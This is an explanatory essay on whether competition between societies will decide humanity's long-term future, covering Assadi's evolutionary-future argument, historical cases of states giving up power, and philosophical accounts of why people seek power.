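Competition can also pressure governments in peacetime. An essay from the Great Transition Initiative, a forum on the global future, argues that because companies and capital move freely, every government has to keep its economy competitive to protect jobs and investment. This makes it hard for any of them to act on global problems such as climate change. The essay probably understates how much choice governments have, since rich countries tax and regulate their economies at very different levels. But a government that would like slower growth still has to consider that employers might leave.

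### Farming spread without anyone choosing it

Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks where competition might lead in the very long run. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future can also contain competition without being evolutionary, since people may set up markets and elections on purpose. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied still counts as a choice if it falls within the range of bargains the dominant actors would have accepted.

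Whether people wanted a future should be judged by what they would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explained that people living in a future shaped by evolutionary competition would probably approve of it, because many arrangements work better when those involved like them. If competition turned everyone into people who loved work above all else, they might be pleased with the result, even though their ancestors would not have chosen it.

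Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their societies could support more people. When growing populations led the two groups to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, until nearly everyone lived in a farming society. Humanity could not have decided this collectively, because nothing like global coordination was possible. Assadi calls this account at least a plausible interpretation of genetic evidence that farming spread through Europe partly because farmers themselves moved.

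Farming societies gained the power to feed more people and take land from others, but according to Assadi, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the hunter-gatherers they replaced. He cites reviews of the skeletal evidence by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert. Researchers compare the remains of hunter-gatherers with those of later farmers. They look for decayed teeth, short adult stature, signs of infection in the bones, and grooves in the tooth enamel, which form when hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth. In many places these signs became more common after people took up farming. Starchy crops encourage tooth decay, a diet based on one cereal can lack important nutrients, and infections spread more easily in crowded, permanent villages.

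This evidence is hard to interpret because someone who dies quickly of an infection may leave an unmarked skeleton, whereas someone who survives it for years may have damaged bones. A cemetery with more damaged skeletons could therefore belong to the healthier population, a problem James Wood and colleagues called the osteological paradox in 1992. The pattern also varies between regions and crops, so a decline in one early farming society doesn't show a decline in all of them.

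Assadi acknowledged in the interview that his example might be wrong and that farming might have been better. Either way, farming spread without anyone choosing it for humanity, which shows that competition can bring about a huge change that nobody planned. But unless the lives of early farmers were worse, the example doesn't show that competition can increase power while lowering welfare. Even if they were worse, total welfare may have risen, because there were eventually far more farmers than there had been hunter-gatherers.

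### Why competition might become harsher again

Modern societies do many things that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many countries regulate nuclear energy more strictly than fossil fuels, although nuclear energy is generally safer and could help their economies. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But he gives two reasons to think that societies' freedom to do such things may be temporary.

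The first is that most people today live far above subsistence, because economies have grown faster than populations. If a fixed stock of resources can support only so much wealth, growth in income per head must eventually stop, and population growth could then bring incomes back down. In the interview, Assadi credited the engineer Eric Drexler with a related argument. Under fixed laws of nature, most tasks probably have a best method, such as a way of growing food with the least possible energy, which technology can approach but never surpass.

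This argument also depends on the population continuing to grow, but people with access to contraception may prefer small families. Assadi mentions the reply that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will make up an ever larger share of the population. He regards the question as open, though, and recommends a paper that disputes this reply. He is more concerned about digital minds, which could multiply very quickly because copying software is easy.

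His other reason is that technology currently changes too fast for competition to sort out which customs and institutions work best with it. A practice that suits the age of coal may be useless fifty years later. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere, and they could then remain dominant indefinitely. Competition might also change what people value. In that case, a later generation that finally managed to end the competition would choose its future according to values that the competition had already shaped. (In space, for example, settlers who spent everything on further settlement might gradually outnumber those who spent some of it on living well.)

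### What could stop the pressure

Assadi thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could free societies from the pressure to compete. A world government could forbid practices that help those who adopt them but harm everyone in the long run, such as a region working its people to exhaustion to undercut the others. It would let people choose their future but wouldn't ensure that they chose wisely. It would also need to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life.

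Multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a common ruler. In Alanya, Turkey, fishers prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting the number of licences and dividing the waters into numbered locations. Each licensed fisher drew a location by lot and moved one place along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Globally, states have limited the use of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

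States often fail to coordinate even when all of them are rational. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the land. But the extra land would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. States also hide information that would help them bargain. For example, the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them.

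Assadi discusses several possible remedies, such as having states deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. However, one side might secretly sabotage such a machine. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but approved fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

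Greater wealth might also make coordination easier, because people who already have a lot gain less by taking more. Suppose a ruler's benefit from wealth equals its logarithm, as some economists assume, and the ruler can start a war that will either double the country's wealth or reduce it to 1 unit. If the country has 10 units, the war is worth the risk only if the chance of winning is above 77 per cent. If it has 1,000 units, the chance must be above 91 per cent. Assadi points out that this depends on current human psychology, which could change. A rich state may also still attack because it fears its neighbour.

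The remaining possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that a group can ignore its rivals. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them until ocean navigation improved. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can attack another. Some futurists suggest that a group could compete hard until it was safe and only then pursue what it valued. This would work only if the group were patient and its values survived the competition.

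### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi uses these three conditions to construct a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all of them fail, then it must be at least as probable as their joint failure:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He offers no estimates, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a world government has a 0.5 chance of arising. If it does not, strong coordination has a chance of 0.4, and if that fails too, a strong defensive advantage has a chance of 0.5. The probability that all three fail is then

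0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15

The figure is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi adds that anyone who thinks humanity may first go extinct, or lose control to AI systems, should reduce the result accordingly. A 20 per cent chance of either happening would reduce 0.15 to 0.12.

The bound can be very low even if no single condition is nearly certain to hold. If each had a 79 per cent chance of holding when the previous ones had failed, the bound would be below 1 per cent. But such figures may be hard to defend, because the failures are probably correlated. A world too divided to form a government would probably also struggle to coordinate without one.

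The premise that joint failure makes an evolutionary future inevitable is harder to accept. Unchecked competition could by chance lead to a future that many people would have chosen. If there were a 50% chance of that, joint failure would contribute only 0.075 to the probability of an evolutionary future, and 0.15 would no longer be a lower bound. In the interview, Assadi said that he focuses on whether humanity has a real possibility of choosing, whatever people would have thought of the result. On that reading, the bound is more secure, but it is less worrying because it includes futures that people would have welcomed.

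Even if competition between groups shapes the future, power need not keep growing. Competition favours whatever helps a group to survive or spread, which could be high birth rates or a persuasive religion. Power is usually an advantage, but a state can ruin itself by spending too much on its army.

### Will rivalry last?

Assadi thinks humanity's past failure to choose its direction tells us little about the future, because for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government. He argues that new technology might make lasting choices possible. An AI that could do almost all human work could enforce laws and preserve detailed information about what its makers valued. It need not age, and people might be able to reset it if its goals drifted. If humans decided what goals to give such systems, he would count the result as a future that humanity had chosen. Much longer lifespans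 could also help choices last, since values often change when one generation replaces another.

Jebari and Adler go further and argue that some form of world unification is likely. They ask whether the risk of human extinction will eventually fall, and they think it would under a "world system of governance". This means global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Such a system could be a single world state or a close union of sovereign ones. They draw support for their prediction from three schools of international relations.

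Realists usually expect rivalry to continue, but nuclear weapons changed some of their minds. In 1947 James Burnham argued that these weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that controlled them all. Daniel Deudney prefers an arrangement in which no state could use its most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed. If it worked, it would reduce the fear behind the security dilemma without giving all the weapons to one ruler.

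Constructivists think states also act on ideas such as honour. One of them, Alexander Wendt, argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and sometimes risk their security for it. He thinks domination is unstable because those who are denied recognition keep fighting for it, while their rulers get little satisfaction from the respect of people they regard as inferior. Wendt concludes that only a world state could guarantee recognition to everyone, and guesses that one will emerge within about 200 years.

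Liberals expect trade, shared institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes practically impossible, as it has among members of the European Union. States tend to keep institutions because maintaining them is much easier than creating them. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. Jebari and Adler expect unification within a few centuries if such trends continue and liberals are right about their effects.

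Fifty years is a short period from which to forecast centuries, especially since world trade collapsed between the two world wars after decades of growth. Mearsheimer also rejects the conclusion, arguing that states use institutions to serve their own interests and will not give up their sovereignty to them, and that oceans prevent any state from conquering the whole world. Jebari and Adler reply convincingly that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyber weapons have made oceans less of an obstacle. They don't discuss his argument about institutions in detail, although it bears directly on whether states would unite peacefully.

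The kind of union also matters. A world union like the European Union might be free of war while its members still competed for investment and customers. It would satisfy Jebari and Adler's definition but might lack the control over competition that Assadi thinks necessary. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that people should manage the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions instead of inventing radical new ones. Whether such institutions could restrain economic competition between their members is a separate question.

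Rivalry can also end because one rival wins. Chu, Peretto and Furukawa (2023), in *Evolution from Political Fragmentation to a Unified Empire in a Malthusian Economy*, model farming states whose populations depend on how much land they hold, and whose share of the land depends on their population and military power. For two states, the ratio of their land is

Z₁/Z₂ = (μ₁/μ₂) × (N₁/N₂)^φ

Z is land, N is population, μ is military power, and φ measures how strongly a larger population translates into more land. Several states survive if φ is below 1, but only one survives if φ equals 1.

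Suppose two states are alike except that the first has 10 per cent more military power. The first state ends up with 1.21 times as much land as the second when φ is 0.5, and 2.6 times as much when φ is 0.9. When φ is 1, its advantage keeps growing until the second state has practically disappeared.

Chu and colleagues suggest that mountains kept φ low in Europe, where many states survived, while more open land kept it high in China. The state of Qin, which had large irrigation works and rewarded successful soldiers with land, conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. If better transport and weapons have made distance matter less, φ may now be higher across the Earth. The distances between stars would lower φ, so a civilisation united on one planet could become divided again as it spread.

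In the model, the winner tends to have strong armies, productive farms and rulers who tax lightly, and its people tend to want many children and little leisure. So by the time conquest ended the competition, the competition would have helped decide what kind of society ruled. A world government formed by conquest might have little wish to stop gathering power, even if it were free to do so.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Assadi draws on, doubts that a less competitive world would come about by deliberate choice. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may be a major reason for so much past competition, and that this competition has helped cultures adapt. Better government could let societies function with less competition, but their cultures might then drift further into dysfunction. Societies that used better government to pursue adaptive goals would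 do much better than the rest, so he expects differences between societies to help humanity adapt in the long run, after a possibly painful transition.

That recovery depends on having several societies to compare. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers what would happen if futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and use betting markets to choose policies, became widespread. He thinks that better government could make larger alliances possible, and perhaps even a world government. If a world government adopted goals that made its society less able to survive, no rival would be left to outperform or replace it.

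## Have societies ever given up power they could have had?

If power helps with almost any goal, and rivals punish those who fall behind, we would expect societies to rarely refuse power, or to suffer when they do. We can test this against history, but a society that stopped growing may have done so because it ran out of land or reached the limit of what its transport could supply, not because it chose to.

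### Rises, falls and occasional jumps

The longest series covers energy use per person, including food, animal feed and fuel, in the most developed parts of the West (Iraq and Egypt at first, the United States most recently). Estimated use rose from roughly 4,000 kilocalories a day in 14,000 BCE to 31,000 at the height of the Roman Empire, then fell by about a fifth and did not pass the Roman level until around 1700. By 2000 it had reached 230,000. Growth averaged about 0.015 per cent a year up to the Roman peak and 0.9 per cent a year between 1800 and 2000, about 60 times as fast. The early figures involve a lot of guesswork, but few historians doubt the fall after Rome or the jump after 1800.

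City sizes followed a similar course. The historian Ian Morris, in *Growth*, puts the largest cities of 1000 BCE at around 30,000 people and Rome in 175 CE at about a million. The biggest city in 1350, Hangzhou, had only about 750,000. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Upward Sweeps of Empire and City Growth Since the Bronze Age* (Chase-Dunn, Alvarez and colleagues, 2006) uses a source that gives Rome only 450,000 people in 100 CE.

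Inoue, Álvarez and colleagues (2014), in *Urban scale shifts since the Bronze Age*, define an "upsweep" as a peak in the largest city's population more than one-third higher than the average of the previous three peaks. This threshold is meant to separate real jumps from ordinary fluctuations. The largest Mesopotamian city peaked at 15,000 people, then 40,000, then 80,000, an average of 45,000, so the next peak had to exceed 60,000. Ur qualified with 100,000 around 2100 BCE. Across five networks of states that fought and allied with one another, they found 18 upsweeps, five comparably large declines and only two lasting collapses. Eight of the upsweeps came directly after a state greatly expanded its territory, which they regard as the cause.

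States rose and fell even more often. In *Power and Size*, Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2017) report 22 upsweeps and 19 equally marked declines in the territory of the largest state. They also find no long-term trend in how unequally power was distributed among the states in each network. States became much bigger, but so did their rivals, so the strongest state's advantage did not steadily grow.

Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, describes the same 5,000 years with a single number. The effective number of states is

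N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is one state's share of the world's land. Four states with shares of 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent give N = 3, because the smallest hardly counts. N fell from nearly a million to 24, with sudden increases in the size of states around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. Calculated from shares of population instead of land, it fell from about 1,000 to 15. Taagepera's trend lines would reach a single world state around the year 4000, but his model also predicts that the population figure will be the square root of the land figure. That fits the starting values well and the latest ones badly, since the square root of 24 is about 5.

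The median large state stayed above half its greatest size for 130 years, and that duration did not change over the five millennia. The trend towards larger states therefore came from successive societies, most of which lost their power within a few generations.

### Did the plateaus reflect restraint?

Between the jumps, the largest states often stayed about the same size for centuries. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation that does not involve anyone choosing to stop expanding. They measured the size, levels of hierarchy and specialisation of government of 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They then tested which of 17 factors in one century predicted these measures in the next. The factors included trade, irrigation, public works, class divisions and belief in gods who punish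 wrongdoing.

Farming and war were the only consistent predictors. Societies grew larger and more complex where harvests were bigger and people had farmed for longer. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron weapons and cavalry, and the variety of a society's military technology had a weaker effect. Models based on farming and public services fitted much worse than models based on farming and war. For size, the best model was

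S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16W

plus a random term. S is a society's size and S′ its size a century later, on a scale where each extra unit means a tenfold increase. A is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, L is the number of years since people took up farming, and W is 0 without iron and cavalry and 2 with both. Because of the negative S² term, growth levels off. With a harvest of one tonne and 5,000 years of farming, S settles at about 4.8. If iron and cavalry then arrive, it climbs to about 6.1, roughly a 20-fold increase, and levels off again.

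On this account, states stopped growing because they had reached the limit of what their farms and armies could support. The Aztecs had effective weapons and a capital of at least 150,000 people but controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, mainly because their troops and supplies moved on foot.

Predicting the next century is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would be, and the data stop before nuclear weapons. Other studies add less independent support than one would expect from their number. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, counts eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which use the same databank as Turchin and colleagues. Still, the result fits much better with the claim that competition selects for powerful societies than with the claim that societies grew to provide better services.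 It also means that a plateau is not evidence of restraint, which would require cases in which a society could have had more power and turned it down.

### The Ming treasure fleet

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions around the Indian Ocean. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans*, no fleet surpassed his until the invasion fleets of the First World War. The historian Robert Finlay disputes popular accounts that describe the voyages as peaceful exploration. He argues that Zheng He was the military agent of the Yongle emperor, one of the most warlike rulers in Chinese history, and that the fleet carried 26,000 troops (*The Ming Voyages*, The Wilson Quarterly).

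The voyages ended because of a struggle over money. The emperor paid for them from treasuries he shared with his officials, but palace eunuchs controlled the goods that came back, so the palace gained revenue while the officials had to find the money. In 1421, lightning burned down three new palace halls. The emperor took this as a possible warning from Heaven and invited criticism, and his officials persuaded him to stop the voyages. He revived them in 1424 but died that year, and his grandson sent out one more expedition in 1431. When an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435, the officials broke up the ocean-going ships or converted them for shallower water.

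China's voyages ended because one part of the state took a source of income away from another, which it could do because the emperor was a child. The court did not decide that China had enough power. Later emperors tried to restart the voyages, but their officials stopped them. The Mongols were also a dangerous enemy on land, and their capture of the emperor in 1449 gave the officials another reason to spend money on the northern border.

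China had no comparable rival at sea. Private traders, many of them smugglers, took over much of the trade, and *Oceans of history, seas of change* reviews research on their extensive networks across Asia. The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* questions whether China's maritime ventures ended abruptly. The state did suffer from its weaker navy when a pirate leader with more than 300 ships besieged Guangzhou for months in 1449. But China did not suffer a major defeat by a European navy until the Opium War of 1839–42, four centuries after Zheng He's last voyage.

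### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is the best-known example of a society that supposedly gave up an effective weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that after 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for more than 200 years. Enomoto, writing on Japanese gun control, notes that most English-language accounts rely heavily on Perrin's book, but that Japanese historians reject its argument.

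Guns were common in Japanese villages throughout the Tokugawa period, and farmers used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged their crops. But the development of guns for war largely stopped. Even Perrin's story that the Dutch offered the shogun modern flintlock pistols and found him uninterested is consistent with this. The Tokugawa shoguns had ended a long period of civil war and restricted contact with foreigners, so they had little reason to want better weapons. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, a blog post by lupusyonderboy, quotes the historian Peter Lorge, who thinks the gunpowder revolution was "not so much halted or reversed as rendered irrelevant by peace."

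Perrin concluded from the case that people can control technology and can live prosperously without economic growth. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review of the book, questioned both conclusions, pointing out that the events took place during a long peace in a closed country. Later events support the reviewer. From the 1840s, as fear of disorder spread, villagers came to see guns as weapons. American warships arrived in 1853 with demands that Japan could not refuse. By 1868, both sides in a Japanese civil war were using imported modern rifles.

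### Nuclear and biological weapons

South Africa is a clearer case, because it dismantled weapons that worked. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s, when its white-minority government was isolated and fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after taking office in 1989, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk announced what he had done in 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account.

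De Klerk said the threat had receded, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. The bombs had also become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that his government did not want a future black-majority government to inherit them. No neighbour could threaten the country's existence, and South Africa has not rebuilt the weapons.

It is harder to argue that the United States gave up biological weapons because its rivals were weak. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop them in 1969, and the country had destroyed its stocks by 1973. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and American nuclear weapons already deterred attack. The advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from research on germ weapons a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Biological Weapons Convention,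 which opened for signature in 1972, bans such weapons but had no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, which caused the anthrax accident of 1979. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The United States had kept to the treaty throughout those two decades or so. American officials had suspicions but did not know how large the Soviet programme was, which partly explains their restraint. Even after learning the truth, the United States did not resume making biological weapons, because it had never depended on them and had kept another kind of power that served the same purpose better.

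Ukraine's experience is a reason not to generalise from these cases. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Those assurances did not stop Russia, a much stronger neighbour, from seizing Crimea in 2014 and launching a full-scale invasion in 2022. However, Moscow had always controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine might never have been able to use the warheads as a deterrent.

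### Fewer children and less energy

No government decided on the two largest modern examples. One is low fertility. Rich societies could use their wealth to support far more people, but most are not having enough children to replace themselves, which takes about 2.1 per woman. In 2024 the fertility rate was about 1.6 in the United States, 1.15 in Japan and 0.75 in South Korea, where it had risen for the first time in nine years. At South Korea's 2024 rate, and without migration, 1,000 people would have about 357 children, 128 grandchildren and 46 great-grandchildren.

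This is strong evidence that people don't automatically use wealth to have more children, but weaker evidence that they have as many as they want. In surveys, people in many rich countries say they would like about two, and many blame housing costs or the difficulty of combining children with a career for having fewer. Governments often regard low birth rates as a loss of power. South Korea has spent more than 200 billion dollars trying to raise its birth rate, and its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, even though North Korea remained hostile.

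Energy use per person has also stopped rising in several rich countries. In Britain it has fallen by more than a third since 2000, and in the United States it is about a fifth below its 1970s peak. Part of the fall happened because factories moved abroad. A corrected figure adds the energy used to make a country's imports and subtracts the energy used to make its exports. For example, if domestic use falls from 100 units per person to 60 while the net amount added for trade rises from 15 to 35, the corrected figure falls from 115 to 95, a drop of 17 per cent instead of 40.

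Those figures are only illustrative, but Britain does import more embodied energy than it exports, so its energy use has fallen considerably less than the domestic figures suggest. Estimates that correct for this trade appear years late and depend on assumptions about foreign factories. They generally show that British energy use still fell over the past two decades, but by less.

Even if a society's energy use really falls, its power may not, because efficiency can improve. Lower energy use is some evidence that people want only so much heating, lighting and travel, but it does not show that the society as a whole wants no more power. American electricity use, for example, was roughly flat for about 15 years and is now growing again, partly because of data centres.

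### When does restraint last?

Societies have sometimes given up power they could have had, in some cases for centuries. In most of these cases, their restraint lasted because rivals were weak or absent. China had no rival at sea, and Tokugawa Japan's restraint ended soon after foreign warships appeared. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons once the threat to it had faded, and a treaty then helped to make the decision permanent. The American renunciation of biological weapons doesn't fit this pattern, since a powerful rival was cheating. It suggests that a society can also show restraint when what it gives up adds little to its security.

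The cases also offer little support for the view that societies stop seeking power once they have enough to live well. Ming officials wanted control of the budget, the shoguns had no wars to fight, and Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were of little use. Low fertility fits this view better, because many people prefer to spend their time and money in other ways, although some have fewer children than they would like.

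The cases are also a biased sample, because societies that gave up power and then fell to a conqueror leave fewer records. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had renounced warfare centuries before two Māori tribes invaded in 1835. The Moriori met to discuss resistance and decided to keep their law of peace. The invaders killed or enslaved them, and by 1862 only about 100 of some 1,700 remained. Historians know about this because survivors told the story and literate outsiders wrote it down, a chance few earlier victims had.

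Suppose, for example, that 100 societies gave up an important form of power and that rivals destroyed 40 of them. If records survive for all 60 of the survivors but only four of those destroyed, historians would know of 64 cases. About 6 per cent of the societies that gave up power would appear to have been destroyed, when the true figure was 40 per cent.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because a ruler who considers invading a neighbour and decides against it may leave no trace, whereas an invasion leaves ruins and monuments. Restraint could therefore have been much more common than it appears from the record, especially where it did no harm. Because nobody knows how large either bias is, a list of known cases cannot show how often societies refuse power or how often they suffer for it.

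## Is power wanted only for the sake of happiness?

It is disputed whether people want power only because it helps them to be happy. Even if they do, they may not stop gathering it once they have enough to live well. Hobbes, who thought of power purely as a means, and Mill, who thought happiness the only ultimate end, both gave reasons why people might never stop.

### Hobbes on keeping what one has

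In the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his present means of obtaining some future apparent good. "Apparent" means that the person thinks it good, so a drunkard's money is power even if he spends it all on drink. Hobbes counted strength, eloquence, riches, reputation and friends as power. He thought the greatest human power was that of a commonwealth, which combines the powers of most of its people. He also thought that power grows, because riches and reputation help their owner to acquire more.

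This definition makes power only a means. Yet in the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, Hobbes attributed to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explained this partly by greed, but he also thought that someone who would be content with moderate power still has to acquire more, because otherwise he cannot be sure of keeping what he needs to live well.

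Whether insecurity leads to an endless pursuit of power depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a village loses one harvest in ten, at random. With three years' grain stored, it would go hungry only if four harvests failed in a row, and the chance of that in any four years is 1 in 10,000. Each extra year of grain makes famine ten times less likely, so a village that accepts a small risk can have enough.

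Rivals are different because they respond. Suppose two states, A and B, each feel safe only if their own army is at least 10 per cent larger than the other's. For both to feel safe, A's army must be at least 1.1 times the size of B's, and B's at least 1.1 times the size of A's. A's army would then have to be at least 1.21 times its own size, which is impossible. However large the armies become, at least one state will want a larger one, even if both want only to live in peace. This is an extreme form of the security dilemma.

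Hobbes's remedy for insecurity was a common power strong enough to protect everyone. He observed that the love of ease, the fear of death and the desire for knowledge all dispose people to obey one. His argument that insecurity drives people to seek more power applies much less to citizens under such a government. It also applies little to a singleton, unless the singleton refuses to accept any risk, like Bostrom's agent that endlessly checks whether it has made 32 paperclips.

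Hobbes had another argument, which doesn't depend on rivals. He described happiness as continual progress from one desire to the next, rather than "the repose of a mind satisfied". Kings who have made themselves secure, for example, go on to want fame, pleasure or flattery. But moving from one desire to another doesn't necessarily require more power. Someone who borrows a new library book every week always wants another, but can borrow them all with the same card. People need more power only if their later desires take more power to satisfy than their earlier ones. Hobbes didn't show that they do, and a king who turns from conquest to pleasure may well need less.

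### Mill on means that become part of the end

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He knew that many people seem to want money for its own sake, although money was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. He explained this by saying that people associate money with everything it buys, until having it pleases them and losing it hurts. The desire to possess money can then keep growing while the desires it once served fade.

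Mill thought the same happens with power and fame, except that these also give some immediate pleasure. People want them mainly because they help fulfil other wishes, but in some people the association becomes so strong that they want power more than anything it could bring them. Power then becomes part of their happiness, as music is for someone who loves it. A shipowner who built a fleet to make his family secure may keep buying ships long after his children are rich, because owning ships is now part of what makes him happy.

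People can keep pursuing something even after it stops giving them this pleasure. Mill distinguished desire from will, and pointed out that people can go on willing from habit what they no longer desire. A civilisation that had trained its officials for 500 years to plan for growth might therefore keep growing after growth had stopped pleasing anyone. Mill added that the strength of a habit is no reason to think its object good in itself.

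Mill wrote that utilitarians should tolerate the desire for power only up to the point where it does more harm than good to the general happiness. This is a moral limit on what people ought to pursue, and a ruler who enjoys power may ignore it.

The weakest part of Mill's case is his claim that desiring something and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact. His only evidence was introspection and the observation of others, and later experiments count against him. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still show the usual facial signs of pleasure when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for sweet food without appearing to like it more. If wanting and liking are also separable in humans, some people may keep striving for power that gives them little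 pleasure, and Mill's account of happiness would not explain why.

### Nietzsche and Russell on wanting ever more

Friedrich Nietzsche, in *The Antichrist*, defined happiness as "The feeling that power increases—that resistance is overcome." On this view, happiness consists in feeling one's power grow, so people do not seek power in order to be happy later. A civilisation with enormous but constant power would therefore have no happiness.

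If happiness depends on the percentage by which power grows, a civilisation's power would have to grow exponentially to keep its happiness constant. The speed of light makes that impossible in the long run, so the civilisation's happiness would eventually have to decline.

This gloomy conclusion depends on measuring power by energy or territory. A mathematician who solves a hard problem overcomes resistance without using more energy than before, and someone recovering from an illness may feel her power increase while she only regains what she had. Because Nietzsche wrote of the feeling of increasing power, a drug might also supply it. He gave no evidence for his definition. In the same passage he wrote that the weak should perish, so he was hardly describing what would make everyone's life go well. *The Will to Power* is a doubtful guide to what he would have added, because he never finished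 it and others arranged it from his notes.

In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell treated the love of power as a basic human motive. He noted that a boa constrictor that has eaten sleeps until it is hungry again, but people remain active even when their livelihood is secure. His example was the Persian king Xerxes, who had plenty of food, clothes and wives when he set out to invade Greece. Russell thought that a moderate income could fully satisfy the desire for material goods, and that beyond that point both individuals and communities would pursue power rather than wealth.

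However, Russell thought that almost everyone wants power in some limited form, but few want absolute power. Love of ease, love of pleasure and timidity restrain the desire for power, and people who doubt their own competence often prefer to follow someone else. Imagination sets no limit to what people desire, but most will do only so much to get it. Russell's evidence was historical anecdotes, which can show that some people are insatiable but not how many.

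He also gave a test for telling the two kinds of desire apart. Someone who wants power as a means already has another aim, such as passing a certain law, and will not be satisfied by power that does not serve it. Someone who wants power as an end chooses his aims by what he can achieve, like a politician who adopts whatever programme is most likely to win.

### What theories of welfare imply about power

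Whether people want power for its own sake is a separate question from whether having it makes their lives go better. Philosophers often follow Derek Parfit in dividing theories of welfare into three kinds:

| Theory | What makes a life go well | The place of power |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of pain | Always a means |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | Part of welfare for people who want it for its own sake |
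| Objective-list theories | Certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, whether or not one wants them | Part of welfare if some form of power is on the list |

Imagine a king whose ministers secretly ignore his orders but let him believe they obey. According to hedonism, he is as well off as a real ruler with the same feelings, so actual power adds nothing. This makes it hard for a hedonist to say, as Mill did, that power itself can be part of happiness. If happiness is pleasure, it can include the pleasure of feeling powerful, but power itself is only a cause of that pleasure.

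On a desire theory, the deceived king is worse off than the real one if he wanted to rule, not just to feel that he did. But even if power is part of one person's welfare, it need not raise total welfare. Russell pointed out that everyone can have some control over their own life, but not everyone can be a dictator over others. If two brothers each want above all to command the other, at most one can get his wish. Many desire theorists count only the desires people would have if they were well informed. On that version, power might add nothing to the welfare of a man who wants it only because he wrongly expects to enjoy it.

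Objective-list theories provide the strongest case that some power has final value for everybody. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which many philosophers discuss alongside these theories, assesses people's lives partly by what they are able to do and be. In his example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the person fasting could eat. Sen thinks such freedom can matter in itself as well as for its results. He also values agency, the ability to pursue goals one has reason to care about, including goals that don't benefit oneself. A campaigner who ruins her health to free political prisoners may exercise a great deal of agency at the cost of her own welfare.

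Capability in Sen's sense is close to the capacity to bring about outcomes one chooses, so on his view power is more than a means. But this doesn't justify gathering energy and territory without limit. The freedom to eat, speak openly and choose one's work requires fairly modest resources, and a state with twice as much energy could use the extra to watch its citizens more closely. The case for limitless growth is stronger if every new option has some value, since growth could always add another, such as visiting one more star. The case then depends on which freedoms count and how much a new one is worth to people who already have thousands.

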